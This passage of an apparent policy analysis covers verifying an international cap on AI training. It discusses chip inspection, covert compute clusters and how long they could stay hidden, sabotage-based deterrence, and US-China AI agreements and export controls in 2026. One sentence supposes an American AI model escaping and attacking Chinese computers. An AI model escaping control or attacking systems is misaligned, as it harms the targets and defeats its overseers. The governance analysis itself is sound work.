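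At a declared site, inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing, because the MIRI draft allows running finished models but bans large training runs. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables could limit a data centre to running models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared computations to check that the results match. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but making it secure against a state that tried to cheat could take two to five years, and people would have to be on site until then. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, because governments are least willing to open them.

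Algorithms leave far less trace, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a better training method or an entirely different kind of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so interviewing many of them would be feasible. Their draft also allows American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations and offers asylum to whistleblowers. But a researcher who supports a secret project, or fears the government running it, may say nothing. A finished but unreleased model is also hard to detect, because it can run on chips that inspectors have approved for other models.

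### How long a breach could stay hidden

The time needed to detect a breach would vary greatly with its type. Permanent inspectors at a declared data centre might notice a forbidden training run within hours or days. A very large undeclared site would attract attention during construction, and Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate existing sites of that size within days or weeks. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, probably before anyone else knew it existed. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days, but the owner of a secret cluster would leave it out.

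The chips have to stay hidden for much longer than any one run takes, which gives inspectors a better chance of finding them. Suppose spies and whistleblowers together have a 10 percent chance each month of exposing such a site. It would then have a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) of staying hidden for a year, in which time it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is some 30 times MIRI's limit but only 3 percent of Aguirre's. Parties to a treaty with the higher limit could therefore tolerate taking longer to find small sites, provided models below the limit were safe.

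Secret research could continue for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. It would threaten the treaty mainly when somebody combined its results with enough chips, so the chip limits would still restrain a party that had cheated on algorithms, though less each year.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also try to stop a rival without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival controlled it, so the state would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The state would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and move on to physical attacks on data centres if necessary.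 If each side expects this, neither makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, which creates an unwritten cap at the level of capability that would provoke an attack.

The threat works only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Let *d* be the chance that the rival detects the project and stops it in time, *G* what the developer gains by succeeding, and *K* what it loses if the rival stops it. Restraint is better for the developer when *dK* > (1 − *d*)*G*, or *d* > *G*/(*G* + *K*). If the loss is as large as the gain, *d* must be above 50 percent. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, as it might be for a government that could rebuild a data centre in a year, *d* must be above 80 percent.

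One objection is that states have no clear threshold for attacking. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves from one model to the next, so a state would have to decide which training run justified a strike. If it struck too early, it would look like the aggressor, and if it waited too long, its rival might already have copied the weights to other sites. Sabotage also leaves the researchers and their knowledge intact, so it may only delay the project.

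The threat may not be credible either. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would risk war between nuclear powers, so leaders might prefer to accept a rival's progress. If they were willing to carry out the threat, a false report could start that war. Covert cyberattacks carry less of that risk, but a developer that expected them would disconnect its systems and repair any damage.

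Sabotage also conflicts with inspection. The MIRI draft would gather chips into a limited number of known facilities, partly so that the other parties could watch them and, if necessary, disable them. A state that fears attack has strong reason to scatter its chips and hide them underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to build data centres away from cities and make them more transparent, but a government will hesitate to reveal a target to a country that threatens to attack it.

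In 2026 the AI Futures Project worked on cooperation backed by such threats. An agreement would add some things that a threat alone lacks, including a limit both sides have accepted, inspectors who can correct a false alarm, and lesser penalties to try first. The threat would provide a penalty, since no court could order either country to stop. Under the MIRI draft, the response would similarly escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to active disruption of a project. If both governments feared catastrophe enough for a pause to be in their own interest, as they can in the model of Roussel and colleagues, they would have little need for threats or inspectors, but a state that was unsure of its rival would still want the penalty in place.

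### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from both governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement for the Chinese side. The two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

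Incident reporting does not limit what a country may train or release. A government uses the channel only when something has gone wrong, so a secret training run that went as planned would produce no report. The channel could still prevent another kind of disaster. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack.

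Some advocates wanted the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in September. IFP, another Washington think tank, recommended using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and prepare verification measures. Preparing those measures would be a real step towards a cap, because some of the technology would take years to develop and the work could begin before either side accepted a limit.

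Xi has been more willing than Trump to speak of restraint. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported that Trump resisted curbs at the September meeting. When the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

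China's official position is a general principle with no numerical limit. Its government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and its safety framework of September 2025 names loss of control as a risk, but neither the proposal nor the framework sets a ceiling on capability or computing power. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which is not government policy, discusses Anthropic's idea of a collective pause and infers that both countries would have to take part. Xi's statements are also weak evidence that China would accept a cap, because China is behind and a shared ceiling would restrain the leader most. An offer to admit inspectors would be stronger evidence.

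At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome more broadly, as "minimum guardrails", but does not specify them. Requiring human involvement in military decisions does not limit how capable an AI either country can build. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

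The United States tightened its export controls on the day of the meeting, with a rule that restricts Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers anywhere now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent says that Chinese customers have ordered few of them because China is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many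 years behind.

That threshold equals about 760 H100s in one data centre or a linked group. A Chinese company that rented slightly less could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, but would need 42 years for 10²⁷. The controls therefore restrict frontier training far more than the small runs that the MIRI draft would forbid.

Export controls are not a collective cap either, because they slow China down without obliging any American developer to slow down. They give China no reason to report on its own chips, and may push it to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors have never seen. But they would give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, and the sales records they require would help inspectors find chips if the two countries ever agreed to count them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business includes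 tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
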